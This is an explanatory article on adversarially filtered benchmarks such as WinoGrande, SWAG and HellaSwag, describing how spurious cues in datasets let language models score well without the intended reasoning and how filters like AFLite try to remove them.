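# Adversarially filtered benchmarks such as WinoGrande and reliance on spurious cues

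## Spurious cues and the reason for filtering

Adversarial filtering is a method of building machine learning datasets in which the builders remove or rewrite examples based on a model's success on them. Builders apply it to training data and to benchmarks, the shared tests researchers use to compare AI systems. It targets questions that a system can answer from statistical patterns alone, without the reasoning the test is meant to measure. The best-known case is WinoGrande, a set of about 44,000 pronoun puzzles that Sakaguchi, Le Bras and colleagues introduced in *WINOGRANDE* (2019). It is based on a much smaller test, the Winograd Schema Challenge.

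One item in the older test is "The trophy doesn't fit into the brown suitcase because it's too large." Readers see at once that "it" means the trophy. If "small" replaces "large", "it" means the suitcase. Twin sentences are two nearly identical sentences like these, in which changing one word or phrase flips the correct answer. In *The Winograd Schema Challenge*, Levesque, Davis and Morgenstern proposed a collection of such pairs as an alternative to the Turing test (their version of the trophy sentence uses "big" instead of "large"). They named the pairs after Terry Winograd, whose 1972 example was about town councillors who refuse demonstrators a permit because "they" feared, or advocated, violence.

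Changing the last word is meant to prevent a program from solving the schema by word association. Suppose a program has only counted which words appear together in a large body of text. The two trophy sentences are identical except for the last word, so any preference based on the shared part, such as for the first noun or for trophies over suitcases, produces the same answer both times, and the program gets one sentence right and the other wrong. Only the changed word could help, but "large" is not especially associated with trophies, nor "small" with suitcases. Levesque and colleagues called a schema with this property "Google-proof". They argued that to do better than guessing, a solver has to understand the situation, in this case that something fails to fit when it is too big or when its container is too small.

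Twin sentences cancel any cue in the words they share, but not a cue in the word that changes. In a looser collection that Altaf Rahman and Vincent Ng published in 2012, "The lions ate the zebras because they are predators" has a twin that ends in "meaty". The answer flips as it should, but each of the two words is more closely associated with the correct candidate. Text about predators mentions lions far more often than zebras, and a program that knows only this can pick the lions without using the fact that one animal ate the other. Levesque and colleagues had warned against such items. In one schema they rejected, women stop taking pills because "they" are pregnant, or carcinogenic. In another, a racecar zooms past a school bus because "it" was going so fast, and they advised replacing the racecar with a delivery truck.

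The word "predators" in the lions sentence is a spurious cue, a pattern that predicts the right answer in a dataset without the reasoning the test is meant to measure. Researchers also call such cues artifacts, biases or shortcuts. The association may be true, as it is here, but a correct answer that relies on it is not evidence of common sense.

### How much the cues give away

The challenge was hard at first. In the only contest its organisers held, in 2016, the best of four entrants scored 58% on a first round of related pronoun problems, according to Davis, Morgenstern and Ortiz's page *The Winograd Schema Challenge*. Three years later, language models scored about 90% on a variant of the test, and Sakaguchi and colleagues asked whether the models had acquired common sense or were relying on spurious cues.

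Trichelair, Emami and colleagues (2018), in *How Reasonable are Common-Sense Reasoning Tasks*, had already counted the items with cues that a person can spot. They gave three annotators the two candidates and only the clause containing the pronoun, such as "get it repaired" with "the tree" and "the roof". The annotators marked an item as associative if one candidate went strongly with the clause and the other did not. All three agreed on 37 of the 273 items, or 13.5%. This figure is probably low, because one dissent was enough to exclude an item. The researchers also tested GPT-2, an early language model from OpenAI. With the better scoring method, the largest version they tested scored 91.9% on the associative items and 65.7% on the rest. Guessing would give 50% on either set.

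The gap is wide, but 37 items are too few to account for much of the overall score. Without them, the model's score would drop only from 69.2% to 65.7%. If cues explain much more of a model's success than that, they must be cues that no annotator notices in a single item, because they appear only as regularities across many. *A Review of Winograd Schema Challenge Datasets and Approaches* (Kocijan, Lukasiewicz and colleagues, 2020) makes this distinction between cues in one instance and cues in a dataset. The review, co-written by two of the challenge's inventors, Davis and Morgenstern, describes freedom from statistical association as the hardest of the original constraints to achieve.

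Evidence of dataset-wide cues came from a different task, natural language inference, in which a system reads a premise and a hypothesis and decides whether the hypothesis must be true given the premise (entailment), might be true (neutral) or is false (contradiction). The Stanford Natural Language Inference corpus, SNLI, is the standard large collection. Its labels describe a relation between two sentences, so a model that receives only the hypothesis should do no better than always guessing the most common label, which scores 34.3% on SNLI. Gururangan, Swayamdipta and colleagues trained a simple classifier on the hypotheses alone, using only words and pairs of adjacent words, and it scored 67.0% (*Annotation Artifacts in Natural Language Inference Data*, 2018). RoBERTa, a much stronger language model, scored 72.0% from the hypotheses alone in tests by Le Bras, Swayamdipta and colleagues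 (*Adversarial Filters of Dataset Biases*, 2020).

Experiments like this are called partial-input tests. The experimenter gives a model only part of each question, and accuracy above chance is evidence of a cue in that part. Such cues are not unique to SNLI. *Mitigating Annotation Artifacts in Natural Language Inference Datasets* (2019) reports that Poliak and colleagues ran the hypothesis-only test on ten inference datasets in 2018 and, on six of them, beat the score from always guessing the most common label. However, high partial-input accuracy does not by itself show that a dataset is flawed. *Test-Time Reasoners Are Strategic Multiple-Choice Test-Takers* (2025) finds that recent reasoning models, given only the answer options of a multiple-choice question, sometimes infer the missing question and then solve it, which takes real skill and is beyond the word-counting classifier that scored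 67.0% on SNLI.

### Writers who repeat themselves

The cues in SNLI came from the crowd workers who wrote its hypotheses. Each worker received a photo caption as the premise and wrote one hypothesis for each label (entailment, neutral and contradiction). Writing hundreds of these encourages habits, and Gururangan and colleagues inferred several from the vocabulary. A quick way to contradict a caption is to negate it, so "nobody", "no" and "never" signal contradiction. So does "sleeping", which rules out nearly any activity in a photograph. For neutral hypotheses, workers added a purpose or reason that the caption leaves open. For entailments, they replaced a specific word with a general one, such as "dog" with "animal" or "guitar" with "instrument". They also deleted words, so about half of the hypotheses with five words or fewer are entailments.

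Some of the habits probably started with the instructions. The example shown to SNLI's workers had a caption about two dogs running through a field, with "There are animals outdoors" as the entailed sentence and puppies running "to catch a stick" as the neutral one. "Animal" and "outdoors" were both among the five words most indicative of entailment, and purpose clauses became a mark of the neutral class. Each item can still be correct. The sentence about animals, for example, does follow from the caption. The problem is how often these features appear with each label, which a reviewer can't see by checking items one at a time.

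Cues can also reveal who wrote an example. In *Are We Modeling the Task or the Annotator?*, Geva, Goldberg and Berant (2019) studied OpenBookQA, a set of multiple-choice science questions, 24% of which were written by one worker. BERT, the language model on which RoBERTa builds, could identify that worker's questions with an F1 score of 0.8, where 1 is perfect. The researchers then trained BERT on some workers' questions and tested it on questions by five others. Accuracy was 12 to 23 percentage points lower than with a random split of the data, depending on which five workers were held out. In MultiNLI, a successor to SNLI with 380 writers and some 400,000 examples, the same experiment lowered accuracy by at most 5 points, and in two cases out of five it didn't lower accuracy at all, so more writers and more data seem to weaken the effect.

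Hiring experts to write the examples does not remove spurious cues. AI specialists wrote the Winograd schemas by hand, and physicians wrote the hypotheses in MedNLI, an inference dataset based on clinical notes. Herlihy and Rudinger found in *MedNLI Is Not Immune* (2021) that the dataset's contradictions tend to deny the premise outright or assert that the patient is in good health.

Language models produce more spurious cues than people do. Proebsting and Poliak (2024), in *Hypothesis-only Biases in Large Language Model-Elicited Natural Language Inference*, gave three models the instructions that SNLI's crowd workers had received and had them write hypotheses for a third of the training captions. BERT-based classifiers given only the hypotheses scored between 86% and 96% on the models' data, against 72% on the human-written original. The phrase "swimming in a pool" appeared in more than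 10,000 of GPT-4's roughly 44,500 contradictions. The models also reused words from the prompt, as the crowd workers had done with "animals outdoors". This matters because benchmark builders now often have a model write the wrong answers to multiple-choice questions. *Answer Matching Outperforms Multiple Choice for Language Model Evaluation* (2025) reports 34% accuracy from the options alone, against 10% by chance, on SuperGPQA, a large question set built with such help.

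### From cues to wrong conclusions

A cue in a test matters only if models use it. An ordinary test set cannot show whether they do, because its items come from the same writers as the training data and contain the same cues. Researchers therefore use out-of-distribution tests, built differently from the training data so that its cues are less likely to help.

The HANS test, introduced in *Right for the Wrong Reasons* (McCoy, Pavlick and Linzen, 2019), gives a clear example of models relying on a spurious cue. The researchers suspected that models trained on MultiNLI answer "entailment" whenever the premise contains every word of the hypothesis. Training would reinforce this rule, because 2,158 of the training examples fit it and only 261 break it. The researchers used templates to generate sentence pairs, half following the rule and half breaking it. For example, "The actor was paid by the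 judge" contains every word of "The actor paid the judge" but does not entail it. Four models that did well on MultiNLI's own test set, including BERT, were almost perfect on the pairs where the rule gives the right answer. They mostly scored under 10% on the pairs where it gives the wrong answer, although chance was 50%. BERT scored zero on pairs that simply swap subject and object.

The builder of a filtered dataset doesn't have to guess the cue in advance, as McCoy and colleagues did, or think of hiding the premise, as Gururangan and colleagues did. The builder trains a model, the adversary, on part of the dataset and uses it to predict the answers to the rest. Examples that the adversary reliably gets right are suspect, whatever the reason, so the builder deletes or rewrites them and repeats the procedure on the new version, typically until few predictable examples remain. AFLite, the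 algorithm behind WinoGrande, only deletes examples. Its classifiers work on embeddings, the lists of numbers by which a neural network represents a text or image. In an experiment by Le Bras and colleagues, a network turned each photograph in ImageNet into 2,560 numbers. Pictures of a chickadee in its usual pose received similar lists, so each was easy to classify from the others, and AFLite tended to remove them and keep pictures of unusual poses.

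People claim that a system cannot pass a filtered test by using shortcuts, and that models trained on filtered data learn the intended reasoning. Le Bras and colleagues argue for milder versions of both claims. For the first, they report that RoBERTa's accuracy fell from 92.6% on SNLI to 62.6% on a filtered version. For the second, they report that a model trained on filtered SNLI data did better on HANS than one trained on the full set.

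The two results show different things. The fall to 62.6% shows that the filtered test is harder for RoBERTa. It does not show how the model gets its remaining correct answers, which may well rest on spurious cues that survived filtering, or how a model trained on the filtered data would behave on other tests. The gain on HANS comes from comparing two models on an outside test, so it would be the same even if the filtered test were full of spurious cues. The gain also does not establish that the model reasons as intended, because HANS tests for only three shortcuts and, as Le Bras and colleagues concede, outside tests may have their own biases.

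Before AFLite existed, Gururangan and colleagues gave two examples of problems that filtering can cause. If a builder deletes every contradiction that contains the word "no", the word then occurs mostly in neutral and entailed hypotheses, and a model can use it to rule out contradiction. The filter has replaced one cue with another, so models can still pass the test by a shortcut. If the builder instead deletes the entailments that a model could identify from the word "animal", the test may become harder to pass by shortcuts. But many of the deleted examples contained the information that a dog is an animal, and a model trained on the remaining data has fewer chances to learn it.

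## How SWAG and HellaSwag replace wrong answers that a model detects

The original form of adversarial filtering changes only a question's wrong answers. *SWAG* (Zellers, Bisk and colleagues, 2018) introduced it along with a dataset of about 113,000 multiple-choice questions. Each question comes from two consecutive captions of a video. A model reads the first caption and the opening words of the second, then picks the most likely of four endings. For example, the right ending for "On stage, a woman takes a seat at the piano. She" is "nervously sets her fingers on the keys".

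In SWAG, the right ending is always the real caption, so only the wrong endings had to be written. People writing them might have fallen into the habits that gave SNLI its cues, so SWAG used a language model instead. The model was an LSTM, an older type of neural network than BERT, trained on books and then on video captions. It generated 1,023 different endings for each question. Most were on topic but described something physically odd, which made them suitable as wrong answers.

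The filter then looks for generated endings that a classifier cannot tell from real captions. It starts with nine of the 1,023 for each question and repeats this cycle:

1. Split the questions at random, with 80% for training and 20% held out.
2. Train a classifier on the training part to score how much an ending looks like a real caption.
3. In each held-out question, find the generated endings that score below the real one. The classifier has detected these.
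4. Replace two of them with unused endings that score higher than the ones they replace.
5. Start again with a new split and a new classifier, until accuracy stops falling.

The new splits matter because a question's wrong endings change only when the question is in the held-out part, which happens about once in five rounds. They also keep the filter from tailoring the endings to one classifier. Zellers and colleagues define the goal as a high value of I(D, f) = (1/N) Σ L(f₋ᵢ, question i), where N is the number of questions, f₋ᵢ is a classifier trained on every question except number i, and L is its error on that question. The best endings for one question depend on those chosen for all the others, so nobody can maximise this value directly, and the cycle only approximates the maximum.

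### One question through two rounds

The table follows the piano question through two rounds in which it is held out. To keep the example short, the question has three wrong endings at a time instead of nine. The scores and the three endings that the filter discards are invented. The other four endings are the published ones.

| Ending | First round | Second round |
|---|---|---|
| nervously sets her fingers on the keys (real) | 0.60 | 0.55 |
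| smiles with someone as the music plays | 0.70 | 0.65 |
| plays the piano on the piano | 0.10, replaced | |
| sits | 0.30, replaced | |
| is in the crowd, watching the dancers | 0.65, added | 0.60 |
| turns to the camera and the camera | 0.40, added | 0.20, replaced |
| sits on a bench as her sister plays with the doll | | 0.58, added |

By the first round, the classifier has learned from other questions that generated endings tend to repeat words or stop early. Two wrong endings score below the real caption's 0.60, so the filter replaces both. A replacement only has to score higher than the ending it replaces, so the filter accepts "turns to the camera and the camera" at 0.40, although the classifier can detect it too. The next classifier gives it 0.20, and the filter replaces it. All three wrong endings now score above the real caption, so the classifier gets the question wrong.

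SWAG's classifier combined four small networks that used surface features of an ending, such as its length, its probability according to the language model, its vocabulary and the order of its common words. The classifier's accuracy fell from about 60% to near chance over the rounds of filtering.

The filter never checks that an ending is wrong. An ending can score well because it is a good continuation, so crowd workers checked the results. Each worker saw the real ending and five generated ones, and on average rated a third of the generated endings as likely. The builders kept a question if the worker ranked the real ending first or second, and dropped any generated ending that the worker ranked first or called gibberish. If a worker ranked a generated ending first and the real one second, the builders also added a training question with the generated ending as the right answer. They added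 about 25,600 of these questions to the training data and none to the test set.

### BERT's score and its explanation

When SWAG appeared, the majority vote of five workers was correct on 88% of 100 questions, while the best model scored 59.2%. A model given only the endings scored about 43%, against 25% for guessing, so the filtering had clearly left some cues in place. Zellers and colleagues acknowledged that subtle cues probably remained, since their classifiers had used only the style of the second sentence.

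Two months later, *BERT* (2018) reported that the model it introduced scored 86.3%, slightly above the 85% that one of SWAG's authors had scored working alone.

To find out how BERT answered SWAG questions, Zellers, Holtzman and colleagues (2019), in *HellaSwag*, trained and tested it on altered versions of the dataset. BERT scored 86.7% on the intact questions and 74.8% when given only the four endings, without the context. When the context was kept but the words within each ending were shuffled, its score fell by less than 10 points. With no context and shuffled endings, it scored 60.4%, which is higher than the best model at SWAG's release scored on intact questions. The researchers concluded that BERT mostly learns to detect the style of machine-written text during fine-tuning, which is further training on a task's own examples. BERT also needed more than 16,000 of these examples to approach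 human accuracy, although 64 were enough to beat the earlier models.

Trichelair and colleagues independently ran the endings-only test and found that BERT scored 70.0%, compared with 80.9% when given the context. They noticed that the machine-written endings still contained repeated words despite the filter, but they took the 10.9-point gain from context as a sign that BERT had some understanding of the situations described.

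These tests show that SWAG's endings contain strong cues. They are weaker evidence of how much an ordinary BERT depends on those cues, because the researchers retrained the model for each altered version. A model that can read the context may use it even where a cue would have been enough. Style also doesn't explain every correct answer from the endings alone. The SWAG team gives riding a horse using a hose as an example of an ending that is unlikely in any context, and rejecting it takes some knowledge of the world. Such knowledge is a weaker explanation for the 60.4% result, because shuffling leaves the model only a bag of words to judge.

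BERT's skill at SWAG also transferred poorly to *CODAH* (2019), a set of questions that people wrote to be hard for models. BERT scored 41.3% on CODAH after training on SWAG alone and 67.5% after training on CODAH's own questions.

HellaSwag then examined which part of SWAG's construction had let the cues through. SWAG's classifiers were much weaker than BERT, so HellaSwag reran the filter on the video captions with BERT-Large, the larger version of BERT, as the adversary. With endings from SWAG's old language model, BERT's accuracy never fell below roughly 75%, because the replacement endings were also easy to detect. With endings from GPT, OpenAI's predecessor to GPT-2, accuracy fell below 30%. The filter can only choose among the endings it is given, so a stronger adversary helps little unless the generator produces endings that are hard to detect.

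### How HellaSwag changed the recipe

HellaSwag therefore used GPT to write the wrong endings and BERT-Large to detect them. It also dropped SWAG's movie captions, kept its captions of YouTube videos, and added passages from WikiHow, a website of how-to articles.

Filtering lowered BERT's accuracy more when the endings were shorter. On WikiHow, accuracy fell to 35% with one-sentence endings, 40% with two sentences and 50% with three. Longer text gives the generator more chances to make a mistake, which makes wrong endings easier for both people and BERT to spot. The researchers chose two sentences, about 41 tokens (words or pieces of words), and called this range a "Goldilocks zone", where most machine endings are nonsense to a person but BERT often doesn't notice.

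The video captions were too short, at about 13 tokens. After filtering, BERT scored 25.5% on them, no better than guessing, but people scored only 60%, compared with 93.5% on WikiHow. Over several rounds of checking, the builders replaced machine-written endings that workers found realistic. They also kept only the questions on which workers agreed most. Human accuracy rose to 94%, but BERT's rose too, to 51.7% on the captions in the final test set. Part of the difficulty the filter created must therefore have come from acceptable endings that were labeled wrong.

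The finished HellaSwag dataset has 70,000 questions, 45,000 of them from WikiHow. At its release in 2019, people scored 95.6% and BERT-Large 47.3%. The best model from SWAG's release scored 59% on SWAG and 33.3% on HellaSwag. Half of the test questions came from activities and topics missing from the training data, and BERT scored 45.0% on these and 49.7% on the rest. Zellers and colleagues extrapolated from the models of the time to estimate that reaching human accuracy without better algorithms would take a billion hours of training on one graphics processor. Far stronger models have appeared since 2019.

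The researchers also used the two datasets to test what models learn from filtered training data. BERT trained on SWAG scored 34.6% on HellaSwag and only 28% on its WikiHow questions, close to chance. They inferred that a model hardly needed to learn general common sense to do well on SWAG. The comparison is somewhat biased toward that result, because they had selected HellaSwag's wrong endings to fool BERT. But a model trained on HellaSwag also scored 15 points lower on SWAG than one trained on SWAG itself, so transfer was poor in both directions.

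### Human text against machine text

HellaSwag kept SWAG's basic design, in which every test question has a right ending written by a person and three wrong endings generated by a machine. A model that can tell human text from machine text can therefore answer without any common sense, and no choice of generator or adversary removes this weakness.

*From Recognition to Cognition* (2018), by members of the same team, had already raised this concern about SWAG and called the shortcut "authorship identification". Its dataset of 290,000 questions about movie stills avoids the problem by reusing each right answer as a wrong answer to three other questions. All the options are therefore written by people, and each answer is correct exactly one time in four. An algorithm picks wrong answers that suit the question but differ in meaning from the right one. BERT scored 27.7% from the answers alone,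 barely above chance. It scored 53.9% when given the questions as well, but not the images, so reusing answers removes the authorship cue but does not ensure that a model needs the image.

*Defending Against Neural Fake News* (Zellers, Holtzman and colleagues, 2019) used a model that writes news articles to examine why machine text is hard to disguise. A language model picks each word at random, according to the probabilities it has learned. In training it only continues human text, so when it continues its own, small oddities build up and the text drifts away from human language as it gets longer. The usual remedy is to exclude improbable words. For the WikiHow endings in HellaSwag, GPT could choose only from the most probable words that together made up 98% of the probability at each step.

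This leaves a different trace, because people sometimes use improbable words. If the generator's probabilities match human usage, the chance that a human text of n tokens stays within the top share p throughout is pⁿ. With p = 0.98 and 41 tokens, that is about 44%, so more than half of the human endings would contain at least one token that the generator was not allowed to write.

A classifier can exploit this only if it can estimate roughly which words the generator assigned low probability, so a classifier built on a similar model has an advantage. Zellers and colleagues note that on HellaSwag's data, a classifier based on GPT was better than a BERT of the same size at distinguishing human text from GPT's. Size also affects accuracy. In their experiments with news articles, a mid-sized detector was 98.7% accurate against a smaller generator, 91.0% against one of its own size and 79.5% against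 a larger one.

Those percentages do not apply directly to HellaSwag, because its endings are much shorter than articles. If the pattern still holds, larger models will find it easier to pick the right ending just by detecting which endings a machine wrote, because the wrong endings stay the same. The original GPT generated all of them, and *Who Benchmarks the Benchmarks?* (2025), an audit of the dataset, describes that model as far inferior to current ones.

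To estimate how HellaSwag would hold up against stronger models, Zellers and colleagues filtered its WikiHow questions with BERT-Base and tested BERT-Large, which has three times as many parameters. BERT-Large scored 63%, which they took as evidence that a stronger model is not enough to solve the task. But it scored only about 41% on the same kind of question when it was also the model used for filtering, so a less favourable reading is that a single step up in model size added about 20 points.

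Zellers and colleagues did not expect HellaSwag to stay difficult for models. They granted that future models might solve it by picking up spurious patterns, and proposed then building another dataset in the same format with the best generator and adversary available. They thought benchmarks should evolve along with models. High accuracy on one version shows only that models have solved that dataset. Researchers could call the task itself solved once they could no longer build a new version that was difficult for the models of the time.

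Rebuilding a test as models improve is a reasonable way to keep it hard, but it does not tell anyone how to interpret a high score on the current version. BERT's 86% on SWAG looked like near-human common sense until a test with the context removed showed that BERT could often choose the right ending without it. Rebuilding also depends on generators making mistakes that people notice and classifiers miss. As generators improve, their endings for HellaSwag's short captions become reasonable continuations, and the builders run out of wrong answers. Zellers and colleagues accept that the task depends on generators and argue that it will remain unsolved until text generation is solved. However, generators may write plausible short endings well before models stop relying on cues, and the builders would then have no wrong answers for a new version. Until then, each new version built this way still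 sets human text against machine text, so it still rewards a model for telling them apart.

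## How AFLite removes predictable examples from WinoGrande

People wrote all of WinoGrande's questions and the filter only deletes questions, so the benchmark does not set human text against machine text. Sakaguchi and colleagues named the filter AFLite, for lightweight adversarial filtering. The filters behind SWAG and HellaSwag train a new adversary in every round, which takes a lot of computation when the adversary is as large as BERT. AFLite runs a large network over the questions once to turn them into embeddings, then trains only simple classifiers. It also needs no replacement answers, so builders can apply it to almost any dataset of labelled examples.

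### Writing and checking the questions

Workers on Amazon Mechanical Turk, an online marketplace for small paid tasks, wrote the questions in pairs of twin sentences and earned $0.40 a pair. Each pair was about two people of the same gender with contrasting traits or roles, or about two objects with contrasting properties. Each sentence had to be 15 to 30 words long, and the twins in a pair had to share at least 70% of their words.

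SNLI's workers had fallen into habits, and Sakaguchi and colleagues expected the same of WinoGrande's workers, since inventing twin sentences from nothing is tiring. So they gave each worker a random WikiHow article. The worker picked a random word from it and had to use that word in both sentences. In pilot runs, this rule made the topics much more varied.

The workers wrote 77,000 questions, or about 38,000 pairs. Three other workers then checked each question. A question passed if most of them chose the intended answer, they agreed that one option was clearly more plausible, and the words next to the pronoun did not give the answer away. For example, "because it was going so fast" gives the answer away when the options are a racecar and a school bus. About 53,000 questions (68%) passed. In the published version, a blank replaces the pronoun, and the solver chooses which of two options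 fills it. The trophy sentence, for instance, would end "because the _ is too large".

Checks like these miss dataset-wide cues, which AFLite is designed to detect using embeddings of the questions. To produce the embeddings, the builders first used 6,000 of the 53,000 questions to fine-tune RoBERTa on the task, 5,000 for training and 1,000 for validation, and then discarded those questions. They used the fine-tuned network to compute an embedding for each of the remaining 47,000.

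### What happens in each pass

AFLite's input is the embeddings and the correct answers. With the settings that Sakaguchi and colleagues published for WinoGrande, it works as follows:

1. Stop if no more than 10,000 questions remain.
2. Draw 10,000 of the remaining questions at random and train a linear classifier on them. The classifier multiplies each number in an embedding by a learned weight, adds up the results, and picks the first or second option according to the total.
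3. Use this classifier to answer every question outside the draw, and record the predictions.
4. Repeat steps 2 and 3 until there have been 64 draws, each with its own classifier.
5. Compute each question's predictability score, the share of its recorded predictions that are correct.
6. Of the questions that score at least 0.75, delete the 500 with the highest scores, or all of them if there are fewer than 500.
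7. Stop if this deleted fewer than 500 questions. Otherwise, begin a new pass with the questions that remain.

In the first pass, each draw leaves out 37,000 of the 47,000 questions, so a question receives about 64 × 37/47 ≈ 50 predictions. If 45 of them are correct, its score is 0.90 and it qualifies for removal, but it stays in the dataset after this pass if 500 other questions score higher. A question with 26 correct predictions out of 50 scores 0.52 and does not qualify.

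The next pass recomputes all the scores, because its new classifiers train without the deleted questions. A question that was easy to predict only because it resembled the deleted ones may now be harder, and the filter will then keep it. The limit of 500 allows the scores to be updated before too many questions are removed. Phang, Chen and colleagues (2021), in *Adversarially Constructed Evaluation Sets Are More Challenging, but May Not Be Fair*, adapted AFLite to filter existing test sets and set no limit on how many test examples a pass could remove. In most cases, the first pass removed more than half of the examples. There is some evidence that removing examples gradually leaves a harder set. On SNLI, Le Bras and colleagues compared AFLite with a shortcut that trains one model and deletes the most predictable examples at once. RoBERTa scored 72.1% on the result, against 62.6% on an AFLite-filtered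 set of the same size.

AFLite needs about 70 passes, at 500 questions a pass, and some 4,500 linear classifiers to cut 47,000 questions to WinoGrande's final 12,282. The final set has more than 10,000 questions, so the filter must have stopped because fewer than 500 questions still reached the threshold.

The scores are less reliable in the late passes. With about 12,300 questions left, a draw of 10,000 leaves out only 2,300, so each question receives about 12 predictions instead of 50. If a question's embedding contains no clue to its answer, each prediction is a coin flip. The question would then reach 0.75 by luck about once in 14 times with 12 predictions, compared with about once in 6,500 times with 50.

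The late predictions are also less independent than coin flips. Any two classifiers share about 21% of their training questions in the first pass and about 81% near the end, so late classifiers tend to make the same predictions, and a question's score depends more on the peculiarities of a single training set. If AFLite keeps a predictable question by chance, it scores that question again in the next pass, but it never restores a deleted question. Some of the last questions that AFLite deleted from WinoGrande therefore probably contained no cue.

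### The filtered and unfiltered parts of WinoGrande

Of the 12,282 surviving questions, 9,248 are for training, 1,267 for development (comparing versions of a model) and 1,767 for the test. About a third no longer have their twin, because AFLite scores each sentence separately and can delete one of a pair and keep the other.

They also released about 31,000 of the deleted questions as extra training data, which brought WinoGrande to 44,000 questions. Every development and test question passed the filter, but AFLite rejected most of the questions in the largest training set. The published article gives the size of that training set as 40,938, but the dataset catalogue of TensorFlow, Google's machine learning library, lists 40,398 questions in the released file, so the article seems to have two digits swapped.

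### Why deleting the highest scorers reduces bias

WinoGrande's builders presented AFLite as a practical procedure. A year later, Le Bras and colleagues defined the quantity that it reduces, which they called representation bias. It is the accuracy to expect from a given kind of classifier on held-out examples when its only input is the embeddings. Let S be the dataset, Φ the embeddings, M the kind of classifier, T a randomly chosen held-out part of S, and M_T a classifier trained on the rest of S. Then

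R(Φ, S, M) = E_T [accuracy of M_T on T],

where E_T is the average over all choices of T. If the two answers are equally common and the embeddings contain nothing that such a classifier can use, R is 50%.

An ideal filter, which Le Bras and colleagues call AFOPT, would consider every subset with at least n examples and keep the one with the lowest R. Nobody can compute it for a dataset of realistic size. The number of ways to choose 12,282 questions out of 47,000 has more than 11,000 digits, and computing R for each choice means averaging over an enormous number of splits.

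However, R can be rearranged into a form that is easy to estimate. For a single split, the accuracy on T is the number of correct answers divided by |T|, the size of T. Instead of adding up the accuracies split by split, one can add up the contribution of each example across all the splits. When every held-out set of a given size is equally likely, example i falls into T with probability |T|/|S|. When it does, the classifiers answer it correctly with some frequency s(i), and this frequency is its predictability score. Each correct answer adds 1/|T| to the accuracy, so the example contributes

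(|T|/|S|) × s(i) × (1/|T|) = s(i)/|S|.

The size of the held-out part cancels, and adding up all the examples gives

R(Φ, S, M) = (1/|S|) Σ s(i).

Representation bias, R, is therefore the average of the predictability scores s(i). (Le Bras and colleagues include the factor 1/|S| in the score, so their R is a sum.) A few dozen random splits are enough to estimate every s(i) at once, and the examples with the highest scores raise R most.

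Suppose four questions score 0.9, 0.8, 0.5 and 0.4, so that R is 0.65. If the builder deletes the first question and the other scores stay the same, R falls to about 0.57. In practice the other scores will change a little, because the classifiers have one fewer training example. Deleting the highest-scoring questions therefore only approximates AFOPT, and AFLite has to recompute the scores after each deletion.

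The approximation can delete more questions than necessary. If two nearly identical questions have the same answer, each makes the other predictable, so both score high and a single pass can delete both, even though deleting one might have been enough. Removing questions one at a time would avoid this, but for WinoGrande it would take almost 35,000 passes and 2.2 million classifiers. Le Bras and colleagues also describe a version that deletes questions at random, favoring those with higher scores. They also mention retraining without a group of examples to see how removing it would change the other scores. They report that the approximation, which takes less computation, worked well, and they leave comparing it with the alternatives to future work.

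R measures how easily a classifier can predict the answers from the embeddings, and it doesn't distinguish spurious cues from knowledge. RoBERTa's embeddings come from a network pretrained on a large amount of text and then fine-tuned on 5,000 questions of the same kind. If the network had learned that large objects don't fit into small containers, its embedding of the trophy sentence might make the right answer easy to identify, and AFLite would treat the question as predictable. Le Bras and colleagues acknowledge that their method may remove examples that are "genuinely easy". The reduction in R therefore doesn't show, without further evidence, that AFLite reduced spurious cues.

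### An experiment with planted cues

Le Bras and colleagues obtained some of that evidence from artificial data, where they knew the cue because they had added it. Each example was a point in a plane, and its class depended on which of several concentric circular regions it lay in. A linear classifier cannot do the intended task because no straight line can separate these regions, but a support vector machine with a radial basis function kernel, a standard method that can draw curved boundaries, can.

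The researchers then gave every point some extra numbers. For 75% of the points in each class, they drew these numbers from a distribution specific to the class, so the numbers revealed the class. For the remaining points, the numbers were random noise. A linear classifier could now do well using only the extra numbers. The researchers ran AFLite on four such datasets, which differed in how far apart the circular regions were. They used 128 splits per pass, trained each classifier on 100 points and deleted one point at a time.

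| Separation of the classes | Linear model, before and after filtering | Nonlinear model, before and after filtering |
|---|---|---|
| 0.8 (widest) | 83.5% → 50.7% | 97.0% → 90.7% |
| 0.7 | 74.3% → 52.4% | 89.9% → 82.5% |
| 0.6 | 74.3% → 53.1% | 87.6% → 77.8% |
| 0.4 (narrowest) | 75.4% → 53.4% | 83.8% → 70.7% |

After filtering, the linear model was close to chance accuracy on all four datasets, while the nonlinear model could still do the task. AFLite had removed most of the points with planted cues without any information about which numbers were the cues. The nonlinear model also lost accuracy, from 6 points where the classes were furthest apart to 13 where they were closest. Part of that loss is probably desirable, since the nonlinear model could also use the planted cues before filtering.

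The experiment shows that AFLite works when a linear classifier can use the cue but cannot do the task itself. Le Bras and colleagues built their artificial data to guarantee this, but there is no such guarantee with WinoGrande. The classifiers are linear, but RoBERTa produces the embeddings through many nonlinear steps, so a linear classifier may be able to detect the result of real inference as well as a shortcut. The artificial data went through no such processing, because AFLite worked directly on the points' coordinates and the extra numbers.

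### What changed in WinoGrande

Sakaguchi and colleagues measured AFLite's effect on WinoGrande by comparing the embeddings of questions whose answer is the first option with those whose answer is the second. They used principal component analysis to reduce each embedding to a single number, its position along the direction in which the embeddings vary most. They then computed the Kullback–Leibler divergence between the two groups of positions, which is zero when two distributions are identical and grows as they become more different.

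Before filtering, the divergence was 2.53, and on a plot the two groups were clearly separate. Removing questions at random left it at 2.51, so having fewer questions does not by itself bring the groups together. A filter based on word statistics lowered it only to 2.42. That filter used pointwise mutual information, or PMI, which measures how much more often a word occurs with a given answer than it would by chance. For each pair of twins t₁ and t₂, the researchers computed

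f(t₁, t₂) = Σ PMI(first option; w) − Σ PMI(first option; w),

where the left sum runs over the words w in t₁ and the right sum over those in t₂. They kept only the pairs with a small difference. Words that occur in both sentences cancel, so f depends on the few words that differ, and the filter can find only cues that lie in those words. They tried several variants of the formula and found no significant improvement. AFLite brought the divergence down to 0.12.

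The questions AFLite deleted suggest why counting words was not enough. In one pair, a monkey loves playing with balls but ignores blocks because he finds "them" exciting in one version and dull in the other. In another, William can climb only beginner walls while Jason climbs advanced ones because "he" is very weak or very strong. In each sentence, the descriptions of the correct option and the pronoun are both positive or both negative, so a model can answer by matching them. The balls are loved and exciting, and the blocks are ignored and dull. No single word reveals the answer, because "exciting" could describe either option depending on the rest of the sentence. The surviving questions that Sakaguchi and colleagues print don't have this pattern. In one, Robert wakes up at nine and Samuel at six, and the solver has to work out who had less time to get ready for school.

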